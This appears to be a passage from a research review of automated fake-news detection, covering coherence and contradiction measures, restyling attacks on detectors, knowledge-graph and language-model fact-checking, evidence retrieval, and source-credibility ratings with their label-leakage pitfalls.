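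Language models can read the whole article at once instead of comparing isolated pairs. Early results were poor. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) tested models including Claude 3 Sonnet on the sort of documents that a question-answering system retrieves before it replies. Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to find. For contradictions inside a single document, accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 45.6%, depending on the model and the instructions. Those models are now old and current ones may do much better, but the test shows that a model can read fluently and still fail to detect an inconsistency.

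### Consistency and plausibility in lies

In studies of news, the label "fake" often depends on the publisher. Psychologists who study lying usually know which participants lied, so their comparison is cleaner. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined the results of 120 samples. Lies were about 0.23 standard deviations less plausible than truthful accounts and about 0.25 less logically structured. Liars also seemed more ambivalent, or gave accounts with more internal discrepancies, by about 0.34 standard deviations.

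These effects point the same way as the early news studies and are similarly small. A difference of 0.25 standard deviations corresponds to an AUC of about 0.57. By comparison, Vrij, Palena and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity*, report a difference of 0.55 standard deviations between truths and lies for the amount of detail, which they describe as the best of the frequently studied verbal cues. Even that figure may be too high, because Luke's simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* suggest that publication bias, small samples and small numbers of studies have greatly inflated many of the published effects. The estimates for plausibility and logical structure each rest on fewer than ten studies, so his warning applies strongly to them.

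DePaulo and colleagues also found that truthful speakers corrected themselves more often than liars and more readily admitted that they could not remember something. A measure that treats every correction as a flaw would therefore penalize honest accounts.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people are bad at spotting lies mainly because the real cues to deception are weak. They found little evidence that people look for the wrong cues. People strongly associated lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59), and the cues that made speakers seem deceptive overlapped considerably with those that accompanied actual deception. This suggests that readers are right to distrust an incoherent story, but that they gain only a little by doing so.

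Fabricated news probably gives them even less. Most participants in these experiments had to lie aloud, often at short notice, while the writer of a false article has time to revise it.

### Text written by language models

Language models can revise a text with almost no effort. In *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025) used a small model to alter the facts in news articles about vaccination, and found that the similarity between neighbouring sentences rose. One of their examples shows that higher similarity doesn't guarantee that a text makes sense. In the altered version of a report on coronavirus cases, the disease has stopped spreading, a map displays "confirmed non-cases", and the data come from the Office of the Tax Collector. The sentences all concern the same subject, so their embeddings are close, but a human reader would find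 the report absurd.

Machine-written text also contains more words that signal logical connections. *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* (Rodrigues, Sturm and Pinheiro, 2026) compared Portuguese news written by people with news written by three language models. The models used 38% to 54% more causal words than people did in fake news, and 52% to 67% more in factual news. A count of such words would therefore be a better indicator of whether a person or a model wrote an article than of whether it is true. A misinformation detector that was 93% accurate on the human-written texts was 75% accurate on the machine-written ones.

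Machine-written text is not always more coherent than human writing. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a comparison by Ilinykh and colleagues, who combined five measures of coherence in stories, including how persistently the characters reappear. Human stories had the highest combined score. The models came close to people on some measures and fell short on others. These were stories rather than news, and a long plot is harder to keep coherent than a 400-word report. Still, the result means that which text counts as "more coherent" depends on the measure, and a detector tuned to one measure might get the direction wrong with another.

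### Restyled articles

A stricter test keeps an article's claims and changes only its presentation. The article remains as true or false as before, so any change in the detector's verdict must come from the presentation. In *MANTIS* (2026), a language model rewrote articles from two collections, PolitiFact for politics and GossipCop for entertainment. Human annotators checked 60 pairs of originals and rewrites from these collections and a Chinese one, and judged that 58 preserved the factual claims. The researchers chose the direction of each rewrite to make the detector's task harder, so the results describe a bad case, not an average one. The table gives macro F1 for five of the detectors, before rewriting and after the type of rewriting that lowered each detector's score most.

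| Detector | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, rewritten | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the collection | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the collection | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without training examples | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without training examples | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
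| MANTIS, trained on rewrites | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

On PolitiFact, the general-purpose language models' scores fell far more than those of the trained classifiers. On GossipCop, their scores had less room to fall because they started little better than chance. The PolitiFact test contains only 90 articles, so differences of a few hundredths mean little, but a fall from 0.80 to 0.57 is too large to dismiss. MANTIS, in the last row, is a partial remedy. For each training article, it finds the rewrite that it currently classifies worst and trains on that rewrite together with the original. This reduces the drop on PolitiFact, but it still relies on having seen similar rewrites.

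Changes in emotional tone had a similar effect in Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth's *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026), where the macro F1 of a small Llama model on PolitiFact fell from 0.73 to between 0.59 and 0.69, depending on the tone. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Prabhjot Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) tested three small open models on three collections. The strongest restyling made the models less accurate than random guessing, but their confidence stayed the same and so did not indicate the drop in accuracy.

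The same weakness can also harm honest publishers. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors classified true news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it. A detector could therefore flag an accurate report as fake if a newspaper had used a language model to tidy the wording.

None of these experiments changed coherence alone. The rewrites altered vocabulary, tone and the order of information together, and the detectors learned or judged from the whole text. A well-made measure of contradiction might still be less affected by rewriting than a measure of style, since a faithful rewrite should preserve any contradiction. Measures of similarity between sentences lack this advantage because a faithful rewrite can change how similar the sentences are.

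### Human readers of machine-written news

Readers do not seem to detect generated fake news reliably either. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, showed 89 people ten true articles about South Africa and ten false versions that GPT-4o had produced from them. Participants rated each article from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The paper reports that ratings were on average 2.38 points from the ideal for fake articles and 1.74 for true ones, which converts to average ratings of 3.38 and 3.26. Readers therefore found the false versions at least as believable as the originals. South Africans relied more on what they knew about the subject, while participants from other countries paid more attention to grammar and structure, but neither group rated the true articles higher than the false ones on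 average.

This is far worse than the large discernment Pfänder and Altay found in their meta-analysis. Ten pairs of articles are a small sample, and most participants were under 25. But each fake article kept the subject, tone and approximate length of a real one, so readers could not reject it for being sensational or badly written, as they usually can.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) summarises a study by Spitale and colleagues, in which 697 people judged true and false tweets. Participants recognised false tweets slightly better when a person had written them (a score of 0.92) than when GPT-3 had (0.89). Most false tweets from either source were easy to recognise, perhaps because a tweet leaves little room for a persuasive story.

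In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 people. Participants rated separately whether each fragment was genuine and whether a person had written it. Their authorship ratings for human and machine text differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, but about 98% of the fragments came from machines. If the judgements were spread in the same proportion, fewer than 50 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. The study supports the modest claim that readers do not find machine-written news obviously artificial.

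## Measuring consistency with existing beliefs and known facts

A false article can be fully coherent, so readers also compare it with what they already believe. Because software usually has no access to a reader's beliefs, most detectors compare the article with a database of facts, documents found by a search, other outlets' reports, or whatever a language model retained from its training text.

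Reader-relative consistency is fit with one person's beliefs, while fact-relative consistency is fit with a record that is the same for everyone. The invented post about fines for garden watering fits the beliefs of a resident who thinks the council is greedy, but conflicts with those of a neighbour who trusts it. Both would get the same answer by checking the post against the council's published rules. Fact-relative consistency therefore avoids the main weakness of political fit, but separate evidence is still needed to show how well it identifies fake news.

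### How beliefs support and inhibit one another

The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, first published in 1989, is one account of how readers decide what to believe. Two beliefs support each other if one helps to explain the other, and inhibit each other if they contradict or compete. A person accepts the combination of beliefs that fits together best. In later work, Thagard gave each link between beliefs a weight. A supporting link is satisfied if the person accepts both beliefs or rejects both, and an inhibiting link is satisfied if they accept one and reject the other. The best combination has the highest total weight of satisfied links.

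Suppose the council denies the rumour about fines. Two residents, one trusting and one distrustful, believe that the council is greedy, which supports the rumour with a weight of 3. The rumour and the belief that the denial is honest inhibit each other with a weight of 5. Both residents also remember the council telling the truth before, which supports the honesty of the denial with a weight of 4 for the trusting resident but only 1 for the distrustful one.

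| Conclusion | Trusting resident | Distrustful resident |
|---|---|---|
| The fine is real and the denial dishonest | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| The fine is invented and the denial honest | 5 + 4 = 9 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| The fine is real and the denial honest | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| The fine is invented and the denial dishonest | 0 | 0 |

The trusting resident rejects the rumour and the distrustful one believes it, although both saw the same post and the same denial. The theory describes what people accept, which may be false, since false beliefs can fit together very well.

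Müller and Holzinger (2026), in *When Truth Misleads*, draw on this tradition but apply coherence to communities instead of individuals. They suggest that misinformation tends to be isolated, meaning that people can accept it only by rejecting foundations that other communities share. To test a way of correcting beliefs based on this idea, they surveyed 45 Austrian students and gave each a score:

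score = ((I + S) − (C + E)) ÷ 4

In the score, I stands for trust in institutions, S for acceptance of science, C for openness to conspiracy theories and E for reliance on personal experience or alternative medicine. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The researchers used the score to balance three groups. One group read conventional fact-checks, another read and compared several perspectives on each claim, and a control group reflected without any material. The claims were about 5G and health, urban trees and air pollution, and vaccines and DNA.

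On a scale from 0 to 10, average ratings moved away from the truth by 0.39 points after the fact-checks and 0.14 points in the control group, and did not change after the perspectives. None of these changes was statistically significant. Müller and Holzinger put more weight on the share of ratings that moved the wrong way, which was 39.3% after the fact-checks and 13.6% after the perspectives.

These results may come from a scoring error. The analysis treats the vaccine claim as true, but the questionnaire in the supplement words it as "Vaccines alter the human genetic material" and correctly labels it false. If participants rated that statement, the fact-check moved them 1.42 points towards the truth, not away from it, and the average for fact-checks becomes about +0.57, compared with +0.09 for the perspectives. The scoring of the tree claim is also doubtful. The claim was that trees "significantly"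 reduce pollution, and the fact-check explained that the effect is small and depends on the street. Participants who then lowered their rating had arguably learned from the text, but the analysis counts this as a move away from the truth.

The experiment tested reading material, not a detector. Müller and Holzinger only propose software to generate the comparison of perspectives automatically and a system to match the type of correction to the reader and the claim. Three claims are also too few to show whether false claims are isolated more often than true ones.

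### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Rome, is the capital of, Italy". Subjects and objects are the nodes, and relations are the links between them. Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Computational fact checking from knowledge networks*, built one from the information boxes on Wikipedia pages, with 3 million nodes and about 23 million links. To check a claim, their program looks for the best path between its subject and its object. A direct link scores 1. The score of any longer path is

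score = 1 ÷ (1 + Σ log k(v))

where the sum covers the nodes *v* between the two ends, and k(v) is the number of links each one has. Nodes with many links lower the score because they connect almost everything. With natural logarithms, a path through a small museum with 10 links scores 0.30, while a path through "United States", if that node had 100,000 links, would score only 0.08. Even a longer path, through two nodes with five links each, would score 0.24.

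Ciampaglia and colleagues tested the program on true and false pairings after removing the direct links that would have revealed the answers. The AUC was 0.95 for films and their directors, 0.98 for US presidents and their spouses, and 0.95 for countries and their capitals, but only 0.61 for US states and their capitals.

The score measures how closely two things are related but not what the relation is, so "Rome is the capital of Italy" and "Rome is not the capital of Italy" get the same score. *Finding Streams in Knowledge Graphs to Support Fact Checking* (2017) describes a partial remedy that favours paths whose relations resemble the one in the claim. This method still depends on what is in the graph. News mostly reports new events involving familiar people and places, and the graph would contain many short paths between a mayor and the mayor's own town even if a story about them were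 false.

### The probability a language model gives to a claim

A language model can score a claim without any documents. A program prompts the model with the question of whether the claim is true, then compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. If these are 0.06 and 0.02, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.08, or 0.75.

*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) tested what such a score measures. Qwen3-14B, a medium-sized open model, was given 2,554 claims that fact-checkers had judged, first as written and then with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. The share of true claims that the model labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because about two thirds of the claims were false and the model now labelled nearly everything false. For the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, the probability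 the model assigned to "True" fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

Masking also makes a claim vaguer, which could explain some of the drop. As a control, Lu and Setiawan used GPT-2-XL, whose training text predates almost all the claims. It labeled more claims true when the names were hidden. They conclude that Qwen had mostly been recalling events from its training text. Its score therefore resembles the feeling of familiarity that human readers rely on. A true report of something new lacks this familiarity, so a model that answers "False" by default will reject it.

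### From a search to a verdict

Evidence-based systems search for documents and then decide what those documents establish. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France." Three passages together show that the claim is true by stating that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France.

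1. **Search.** One search ranks passages by the words they share with the claim, and another by similarity of meaning, using embeddings. To merge the two lists, the program gives each passage 1 ÷ (60 + rank) from each list, counting ranks from zero. A passage that comes first in one list and third in the other gets 1/60 + 1/62, or about 0.033.
2. **Selection.** A second model compares the claim with each candidate, and the program keeps at most eight passages.
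3. **Follow-up.** The passage about Alder is easy to miss, because "France" is the only content word it shares with the claim. Some systems notice the gap and search again, asking which country Alder is in.
4. **Inference.** A language model compares the claim with the selected passages. No single passage entails the claim, but the three together do.
5. **Verdict.** The system answers "supported". If the last passage had placed Alder in Belgium, the answer would be "refuted", and without that passage it would be "not enough information".

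The inference step is the same task as natural language inference within one text, except that the evidence comes from outside the article. It also solves the knowledge graph's problem with negation, since "Alder is not in France" would contradict the claim.

A fact-checking system can find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a system that checked a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The system found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions, and the model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was false, but the model then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

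### How well evidence-based checking works

AVeriTeC, the main test of how well systems check real-world claims, contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. It adds a fourth verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes the test's 2025 competition, in which a correct verdict counted only if the system also found good enough evidence.

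Retrieved evidence can greatly improve accuracy. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o alone was 53.2% accurate on AVeriTeC's development claims, while InFact, a system that gives the same model retrieved documents, reached 72.4%. The best system listed, HerO, reached 75.2%. But GPT-4o mini did worse in a retrieval system called Papelo (41.5%) than alone (46.8%). For comparison, always answering "refuted" would have been right for 66% of the claims in a sample of 100 that Pavlíček and colleagues took from AVeriTeC.

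Pavlíček and colleagues tried to separate search failures from judgement failures, using a small open model with 9 billion parameters. They first gave it small collections containing only evidence that human annotators had chosen. Accuracy was 81% on FEVER, a set of claims written from Wikipedia, 74% on a harder version of FEVER, and 65% on AVeriTeC, slightly below the "refuted" baseline. The search had found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system wrongly left 34 true or false claims undecided, although the model had been given complete evidence for 33 of them.

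When the system had to search all of Wikipedia or a large web archive, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. More elaborate search methods, including an agent that chose its own searches, did not restore the lost accuracy. A stronger model might use the same evidence better, but the experiment shows that neither a good search nor a good model is enough alone.

Large commercial models also depended on the information they were given. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, now several generations old, on about 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Without outside information, standard models had a macro F1 between about 0.1 and 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models. Given summaries of PolitiFact's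 articles, the best model reached 0.90. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so this part of the test mainly measured whether a model could pick the right article and repeat its rating.

A model may give a correct verdict without relying on the evidence provided. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models for a verdict and the sentences that supported it, deleted those sentences, and asked again. A model relying only on the evidence should eventually answer "not enough information". On FEVER, GPT-4o mini initially gave the correct verdict for 87% of claims, and still did for about 39% after one deletion and 19% after four. Some of the remaining sentences may have been valid evidence, especially after the first deletion, but Deng and colleagues attribute much of the persistence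 to knowledge stored in the model.

They then trained a small Llama model on examples with and without the necessary evidence. It was 96% accurate with the full evidence and almost always withdrew its verdict after one deletion. A model trained the ordinary way, on examples that always included the evidence, was similarly accurate but kept about 89% of that accuracy after four deletions. It may never have learned to abstain. The tests excluded claims for which annotators had found too little evidence, so they don't show how well the remedy works when the available evidence is incomplete from the start.

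### Agreement between outlets

A news article's claims can also be compared with what other outlets report. A program can group articles about the same event, extract their main claims, and use natural language inference to count how many outlets confirm or contradict each one. This differs from measuring popularity among readers because it counts reports rather than shares. The counts would test the prediction by Cao, Metzger and Zafarani that fake news agrees less with other outlets' reporting.

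The number of outlets confirming a story is useful only if they checked it independently. Suppose each outlet confirms 60% of true stories and 20% of false ones, and a story starts with even odds of being false. One confirmation divides those odds by 3. Three independent confirmations divide them by 27, which leaves a probability of about 4% that the story is false. If two of the outlets copied the third, the three reports count as one confirmation, and the probability is 25%.

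Newspapers routinely print the same agency report, so one mistake can appear on dozens of sites. Software can remove some duplicates. Lu and Setiawan, for instance, discard a piece of evidence if it shares at least 80% of its content with another. A rewritten version would pass this filter, and language models make rewriting easy. A count of confirming reports can also make a true story look doubtful, because an exclusive has no confirmation on the day it appears.

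### New events and unreliable records

Breaking news is the hardest case for every method in this section. A knowledge graph has no links for an event that happened this morning, a language model was not trained on it, and a search may find only the report being checked. Tests on old claims don't reveal this problem because evidence about them has since appeared online. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news.

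Lu and Setiawan estimated how much a model's fact-checking accuracy depends on evidence published after the claim. They tried to date the documents supplied with 2,513 AVeriTeC claims and found no earlier evidence for 54% of the claims. This figure overstates the shortage, because many pages had no reliable date. Qwen3-14B was 78.2% accurate when it saw only evidence dated before the claim, and 84.4% accurate when it also saw later pages. The later pages raised accuracy by 3.1 points for claims that had some earlier evidence and by 9.0 points for claims that had none.

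Pages published after a claim can also contain the answer, and a search for an old claim often finds the article in which a fact-checker rated it. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) describes a collection built by excluding more than 150 fact-checking sites and restricting searches to pages from before each claim. Date restrictions don't always work, however. Lu and Setiawan cite a study in which search engines returned later pages despite them. Outside the laboratory, someone could deliberately contaminate the evidence by publishing several pages that support a false story before releasing the story itself.

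Some messages make claims that no public record will ever cover. In *Towards a New Science of Disinformation*, Pinhanez, Flores and colleagues (2022) expect more falsehoods aimed at individuals, such as a faked message from an acquaintance asking for money. Refuting one may require private information that no search engine has.

The record can also be wrong or overstate how certain a claim is. Lu and Setiawan cite the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim until May 2021, then allowed them because the hypothesis was attracting serious attention. The reversal did not show that the claim was true, but a detector built on the earlier consensus would have called it false with too much confidence. Such a detector could also wrongly flag any true report that overturns an accepted belief.

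"Not enough information" is the safest answer in such cases, but current systems handle it badly. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in the second AVeriTeC competition, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. A detector with only two labels, true and fake, cannot give this answer, so it has to treat the absence of evidence as a sign that the claim is true or that it is fake.

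### When a cue becomes a fact-check

*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) classifies checking claims against encyclopedias, knowledge graphs or even language models as fact-checking. It defines a credibility signal more loosely, as any small unit of information that someone uses as evidence in assessing credibility. These signals include the truth of individual claims, so the two categories overlap.

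It is more useful to distinguish fact-checking from the use of cues by whether the verdict depends on evidence about the particular claim. A short path in a knowledge graph shows that two things are related, and a high probability from a language model may show only that the claim is familiar. Both are cues, because they can favour a false claim as easily as a true one with the same names. A system that finds Alder on a list of French cities, and would change its verdict if the list put Alder in Belgium, is checking a fact. Deng and colleagues' deletion test can show whether a system is checking facts or relying on cues, even when its answers look the same.

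A system that finds a published fact-check and repeats its verdict falls somewhere between checking a claim and relying on a cue. In DeVerna and colleagues' study, GPT-4o with web search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. This is useful to someone who has not seen the article, but the verdict is only as reliable as PolitiFact, and the system cannot help with a claim that nobody has checked. A program that finds no fine in the council's current watering rules has begun to check the garden post's claim. The absence of newspaper reports about the fine is only a cue, and a weak one if the town has no newspaper.

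## Measuring the credibility of the source

When a story breaks, there may be no record to check it against, but its author, account or publisher usually has a history. Readers often assess a message by its source, and software can do the same. Few detectors measure a source's expertise or trustworthiness directly. Most use its past publications, reviewers' opinions of it, or its ties to other sources. The 2014 Twitter system rated a source only by how unevenly users retweeted it.

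| Feature | What the program records | With a new source |
|---|---|---|
| Author's record | Earlier true and false articles under the same name | No record |
| Speaker's record | Fact-checkers' ratings of the person's earlier statements | No record |
| Expert rating | A score from an organisation that reviews outlets | No score until someone reviews it |
| Site characteristics | Details such as the web address or whether the site has a Wikipedia page | Available at once, but often easy to change |
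| Links between websites | Which sites link to it, and which it links to | Few links at first |
| Publisher identifier | The outlet's name, treated as a category | The classifier has learned nothing about it |

A politician's record might show three statements that fact-checkers rated true, five half true and two false. The program has to leave out the statement it is classifying. If a speaker has only one rated statement and the record includes it, the record reveals that statement's rating. Fact-checkers tend to choose statements they have some reason to doubt, so the record is not a fair sample of what the person says.

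### Authors and their records

Sitaula, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility-based Fake News Detection*, tested how much a classifier could learn from information about an article's authors. They used 406 articles from around the time of the 2016 US election, roughly half of them fake. The fake articles listed 0.66 authors on average and the true ones 1.97. Authors were also mostly consistent, as 58 of the 69 with at least two dated articles in the collection had published only true news or only fake news.

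The researchers then trained several classifiers on three source features: the number of authors, and how many true and how many fake articles those authors had published before. The best classifier reached a macro F1 of 0.77. With 23 features of the text, such as its length, sentiment and readability, the best score was 0.68, and with all 26 features it was 0.80. The source features were therefore more useful than these text features, which raised the best score by only 0.03 when added to the source features.

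The test does not show how well the method would work on unfamiliar authors. Sitaula and colleagues divided the articles into ten groups and tested the method on each group after training it on the other nine, so articles by the same author could appear in both the training and test data. Some of the "authors" were organisations such as CNN and the Associated Press, so an author's record was sometimes a publisher's record.

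The number of authors does not depend on a history, but it may partly reflect how the data were collected. The published counts imply that at least 27 of the 37 articles with no recorded web address were fake, so the records for fake articles were less complete. Some bylines may also have been lost during collection. One recorded author of fake news was "About Stryker", which looks more like a web page heading than a person's name.

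Site characteristics did worse. Earlier researchers had used details such as whether an address begins with "https". In this collection, 14 of the 15 articles with such an address were fake. This is a small sample, but "https" only indicates that a reader's connection to the site is encrypted, which has no bearing on whether the site's articles are true.

### Links between websites

A publisher can easily change its own pages, but it has less control over who links to them. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang et al., 2026) therefore uses links to rate the credibility of whole websites. It builds monthly maps of websites and the links between them from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The maps for the three months analysed, October to December 2024, each contain at least 45 million websites and about a billion links.

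To read the map they used a graph neural network, which works roughly as follows:

1. Each website starts with a list of numbers, either random or an embedding of the site's text.
2. The network updates each list by combining it with the lists of linked websites.
3. It repeats the update, so that information arrives from websites two or three links away.
4. A final step turns each list into a credibility score.

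Running the update three times instead of once reduced the average error slightly, from 0.138 to 0.129, when the network sampled 30 linked websites at each step.

Kondrup and colleagues gave the program two tasks. The first used 11,520 websites with expert ratings from 0 to 1, and the program had to predict the ratings of websites it had not seen in training. In the second, it had to label websites as reliable or unreliable, using a collection of about 662,000. The table gives the best results for December 2024 with each kind of information.

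| Information used | Average error in rating | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (same answer for every website) | 0.167 | 53.0% |
| Links | 0.128 | 68.9% |
| Text | 0.118 | 72.8% |
| Links and text | 0.111 | 83.6% |
| Links and text from several months | 0.107 | 85.0% |

Links and text together did better than either alone on both tasks. But the 85% result is weak evidence of performance on news, because about 98% of the labelled websites came from collections of phishing sites, which imitate legitimate services to steal passwords, and of legitimate sites for comparison. The features that identify misleading news sites evidently do not identify phishing sites, since a model trained only on the misinformation part of the collection labelled 47.1% of the full test set correctly, which is worse than giving every website the same label.

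The rating task is closer to the problem of fake news, and the gain there is moderate. The best model's average error was about a third smaller than the error from giving every website the mean rating. The model's largest error was 0.515, enough to put a website that experts rated 0.9 below 0.4.

Links also change quickly. Only 19% of them appeared in all three months. A model that used links alone labelled 73.0% of websites correctly in October, the month it was trained on, and 47.5% in November. With text added, it labelled 81.4% correctly in October and 81.2% in November.

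Outlets are also linked by the stories they copy from one another. *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021) builds a network from these links and uses an outlet's position in it as a feature. Earlier work had found that such networks divide into communities, including mainstream and hyper-partisan media. An unreliable outlet could try to improve its position by copying a news agency's reports, but getting reputable outlets to copy its own would be harder.

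### When the classifier recognises the outlet

Checking articles one at a time is slow, so many datasets use publisher-level labels, which mark an article true or fake based on who published it. Researchers can then label a million articles by rating a few hundred websites. This also creates label leakage, where the data contain a clue to the label that has nothing to do with the task, in this case the outlet's identity.

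Imagine two outlets with 100 articles each. The *Courier* is reliable, so all its articles carry the label "true", although four are false. The *Eagle* is unreliable, so all its articles carry the label "fake", although only 40 are false. Every *Courier* article ends with the words "Courier staff". A researcher picks 160 of the 200 articles at random for training and keeps the other 40 for testing.

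A classifier can get all 40 test labels right by looking for "Courier staff". If someone then fact-checked each of the 200 articles, the classifier would be right about only 136 of them, or 68%, because it would pass the *Courier*'s four false stories and flag 60 accurate articles in the *Eagle*. It cannot tell true articles from false ones within either outlet, and testing it on publisher-level labels would not reveal this.

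Suppose every true article in a classifier's training data contains the words "Courier staff" and every fake one mentions the *Eagle*. The classifier could learn to label articles true if they contain "Courier staff" and fake otherwise, or fake if they mention the *Eagle* and true otherwise. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the data gives no reason to prefer either. But if the classifier is then given 100 articles from the *Herald*, a third outlet as reliable as the *Courier*, the first rule would flag them all as fake and the second would pass them all.

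Deleting the outlets' names would help only a little, because a classifier can also recognise an outlet by its usual subjects, punctuation, sentence length or the newsletter notice at the foot of each page.

### Testing on unseen outlets

The remedy is to divide the data by website, so that no outlet has articles in both the training and the test data. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, compared this with the usual random split. They used NELA, a large collection of news from 2018 in which each article is labelled with its website's rating. As a control, they kept the random split but shuffled the labels among the websites. The labels then no longer reflected reliability, so a classifier could do well only by recognising the website.

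| Classifier | Random split | Split by website | Random split, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, title only | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, title only | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

Chance accuracy is 50% in every column. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, was almost as accurate with meaningless labels as with real ones. Its 96.9% accuracy could therefore come almost entirely from recognising websites.

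The model still labelled 80.4% of articles correctly on average when their websites were not in its training data, so some of what it had learned applied to other sites. Accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90% over five runs, depending on the choice of websites. Zhou and colleagues found that the model did best on websites resembling those with the same label in its training data. They expect new unreliable sites to behave differently from old ones, which would put accuracy in real use nearer the bottom of that range. The model was more accurate on articles about sport than on those about politics.

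New events reduced the models' accuracy much less than new outlets did. Zhou and colleagues trained models on news from 2018 and tested them on news from each month of 2019. Accuracy did not clearly fall over time, though they caution that a major event such as COVID-19 might have changed that.

In *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, Przybyła (2020) compared random splits with splits by topic and by source, using 103,219 pages from 223 websites, and found the same contrast.

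| Classifier | Random split | Unseen topics | Unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 99.1% | 98.9% | 70.8% |
| BERT | 99.8% | 99.7% | 79.6% |
| Style features | 92.7% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| Neural network that averages over sentences | 89.9% | 89.2% | 82.5% |

The neural network in the last row scored worst on the random split but best on unseen sources, so a researcher who tested only on random splits would have chosen BERT instead. Przybyła designed the network to look for signs of low credibility in every sentence, so that it could not rely on a single mention of the outlet's name. For a similar reason, the style features count things like parts of speech and emotional words instead of particular words.

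Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020) call this problem "cross-source failure" in *Conquering Cross-source Failure for News Credibility*. Splitting the data by source exposes the failure but does not change the labels. Przybyła's best classifier predicts what kind of outlet published a page, with 82.5% accuracy. Torabi Asr and Taboada, in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, conclude that a source's reputation is not enough to predict whether individual articles are true. Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, blame publisher-level labels for much of the poor performance on new datasets.

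The labels may not measure reliability. Przybyła took the fake sites from a list by PolitiFact journalists, but the credible ones from a survey that asked Americans which outlets they trusted. Half of the corpus is therefore labelled by public opinion, which is closer to general acceptability than to source credibility.

### Who rates the outlets

Outlet ratings are more practical than most other evidence because they are available as soon as an article appears, and there are far fewer websites to rate than articles. The best-known raters include NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, and Media Bias/Fact Check, whose ratings Zhou and colleagues used. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* treats any site with a NewsGuard score below 60 as unreliable, which is common practice. This threshold gives sites that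 score 59 and 60 opposite labels, although they may hardly differ.

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) report in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that raters of news domains largely agree with one another. They combine six sets of ratings into one number, using the weighted combination that captures as much of the variation in the ratings as possible. Kondrup and colleagues took their target scores from this work.

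Agreement between organisations makes it unlikely that a credibility rating reflects only one organisation's whim. It is weaker evidence that the ratings are right, since raters may apply the same journalistic norms or consult the same fact-checks, and so make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure agreement only for outlets that more than one organisation has rated.

The criteria come mainly from professional judgement. Heuer and Glassman (2024), in *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, point out that NewsGuard's widely used list of nine criteria has no empirical grounding. Some of the nine concern conduct, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false content and whether it corrects errors. Others concern disclosure of who owns, runs and writes for the site, and of which items are advertisements. Disclosure helps readers, but a dishonest publisher can still invent an editor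 and label its advertisements correctly.

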